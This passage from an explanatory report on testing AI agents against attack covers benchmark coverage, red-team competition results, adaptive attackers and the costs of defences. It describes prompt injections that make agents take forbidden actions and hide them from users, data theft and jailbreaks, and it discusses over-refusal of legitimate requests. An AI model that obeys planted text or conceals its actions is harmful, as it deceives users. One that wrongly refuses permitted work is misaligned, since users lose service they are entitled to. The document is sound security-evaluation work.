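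The researchers designed a taxonomy with 507 entries at its finest level and used the model to assign most of the attacks to entries. Human reviewers checked 200 of the model's assignments and found 92% correct. Of the 507 entries, 401 contained at least one attack. The other 106 covered attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned but that the researchers thought plausible or knew from elsewhere. The researchers then placed every entry in a grid of 24 cells, which combined four attacker targets with six kinds of defence to get past.

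The six benchmarks in the audit covered at most six cells. Four of them, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, test only whether a user can make a model produce forbidden text. The other two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test whether planted text can hijack an agent's tools or steal data. No benchmark tested service disruption, although one published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens while reasoning. None tested attacks on a model's internal workings, many of which a customer renting a model could not carry out. The benchmarks also omitted direct attempts to extract information, and planted text that makes a model produce forbidden content, such as a hotel's page that triggers lock-breaking instructions.

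The benchmarks cover 25% of the taxonomy's cells, but that figure gives a cell with one entry the same weight as a cell with 125. Measured by entries, they cover about 80%. Iyer and colleagues object that counting entries rewards benchmarks for testing whatever researchers already study most. The objection is fair, but counting cells is also arbitrary, and the cells that matter most to a company are the ones that match its own system.

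The audit's own table also contradicts its claim that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells, since InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. One of those cells, the theft of information through indirect injection, contains no taxonomy entries, even though EchoLeak stole information this way. Such attacks were probably classified under tool hijacking. The grid also has no clear place for false answers, so a benchmark could cover all 24 cells without testing for false praise of a hotel. Near-target tests such as NTBench address part of that gap.

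### Two public competitions

People competing for prizes can find attacks that no existing list includes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. One agent was a medical clerk that was forbidden to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed at least once on every target behaviour. The table shows the average success rates.

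| Type of violation | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both routes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Confidentiality breach | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objectives, such as overcharging for insulin | No result | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Every type | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Confidentiality breaches and prohibited actions look about equally common in the last column, but prohibited actions were the hardest violation to obtain by asking the agent directly and the easiest to obtain through planted text. A company that tested its agent only in the chat window would have badly underestimated the risk of prohibited actions. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the scenarios differed and participants chose where to spend their effort.

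The overall rate of 12.7% also seems to conflict with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%. The published rates are per user session, and a participant could presumably make several attempts in one session.

The 2026 successor study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a model graded the reply. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

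The success rate for indirect attacks was eight times lower in the second competition, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the second competition used different models and scenarios, required attackers to conceal the attack, and calculated its rate over every attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The denominator matters even more for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The travel company would learn more from the scenario figure, which shows how many kinds of attack determined people eventually managed.

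Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran without reasoning. But the average includes thousands of failed experiments, so a criminal with a working attack would succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. This is strong evidence that attempts are not independent, since an attack that had succeeded once was much more likely to succeed again.

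Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still about 2.3%.

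### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than tests with fixed prompts suggest. NIST and the UK institute developed new attacks for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each response can learn what the defence blocks and what it lets through, whereas the prompts in a fixed set never change.

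Test results also depend on which model the attacks were collected from. In the 2026 study, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tested Opus 4.5 only with attacks collected from the weaker model would have given it a perfect score.

Ordinary software needs adaptive testing as well. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote two versions of the code that checks an agent's requests, one simple and one careful. Both let 15% of attacks through when the simulated attackers did not vary the details of a request. When the attackers varied them, for example by adding their own address to a list of recipients, the simple version failed in 85% of campaigns and the careful one in 31%.

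This kind of test needs few resources because it doesn't involve a language model. The travel company's testers can assume that the attacker controls the model completely and send refund requests straight to the payment software, such as one for $900, one for a second refund on the same booking, and one for a negative amount. If the software rejects every request it should, the testers don't need to run 30,000 conversations to estimate how often the model submits an excessive refund request.

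### What a defence costs

An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers should therefore also measure how often the system refuses legitimate requests and how often it completes legitimate tasks. They should measure completion both with and without attacks, because if suspicious text makes the assistant abandon a booking, a rival hotel could use that text to drive customers away.

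How much a defence reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks depends on the tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues cite results in which an agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The reduction was far larger in *The Devil is in the Context*, where the protected agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. The travel company should measure the reduction on its own customers' requests.

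Extra layers can also reduce usefulness more than they improve security. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding a filter and markings on untrusted text to the strongest software checks cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 98% to 93%. The additions stopped most of the remaining single attacks, but when the model was fully compromised, attacks succeeded 23% of the time with or without them. One design needed 0.57 human approvals per ordinary task, and the simulation assumed that tired reviewers miss more attacks.

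Models that wrongly refuse fewer legitimate requests also tend to comply with more malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Reporting only one kind of error would make either model look simply better or worse.

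The legitimate requests in such a test must include some that resemble attacks. If the travel company's testers ask only about breakfast and parking, they will find almost no wrongful refusals. They should also ask what a guest can do when her room door won't open.
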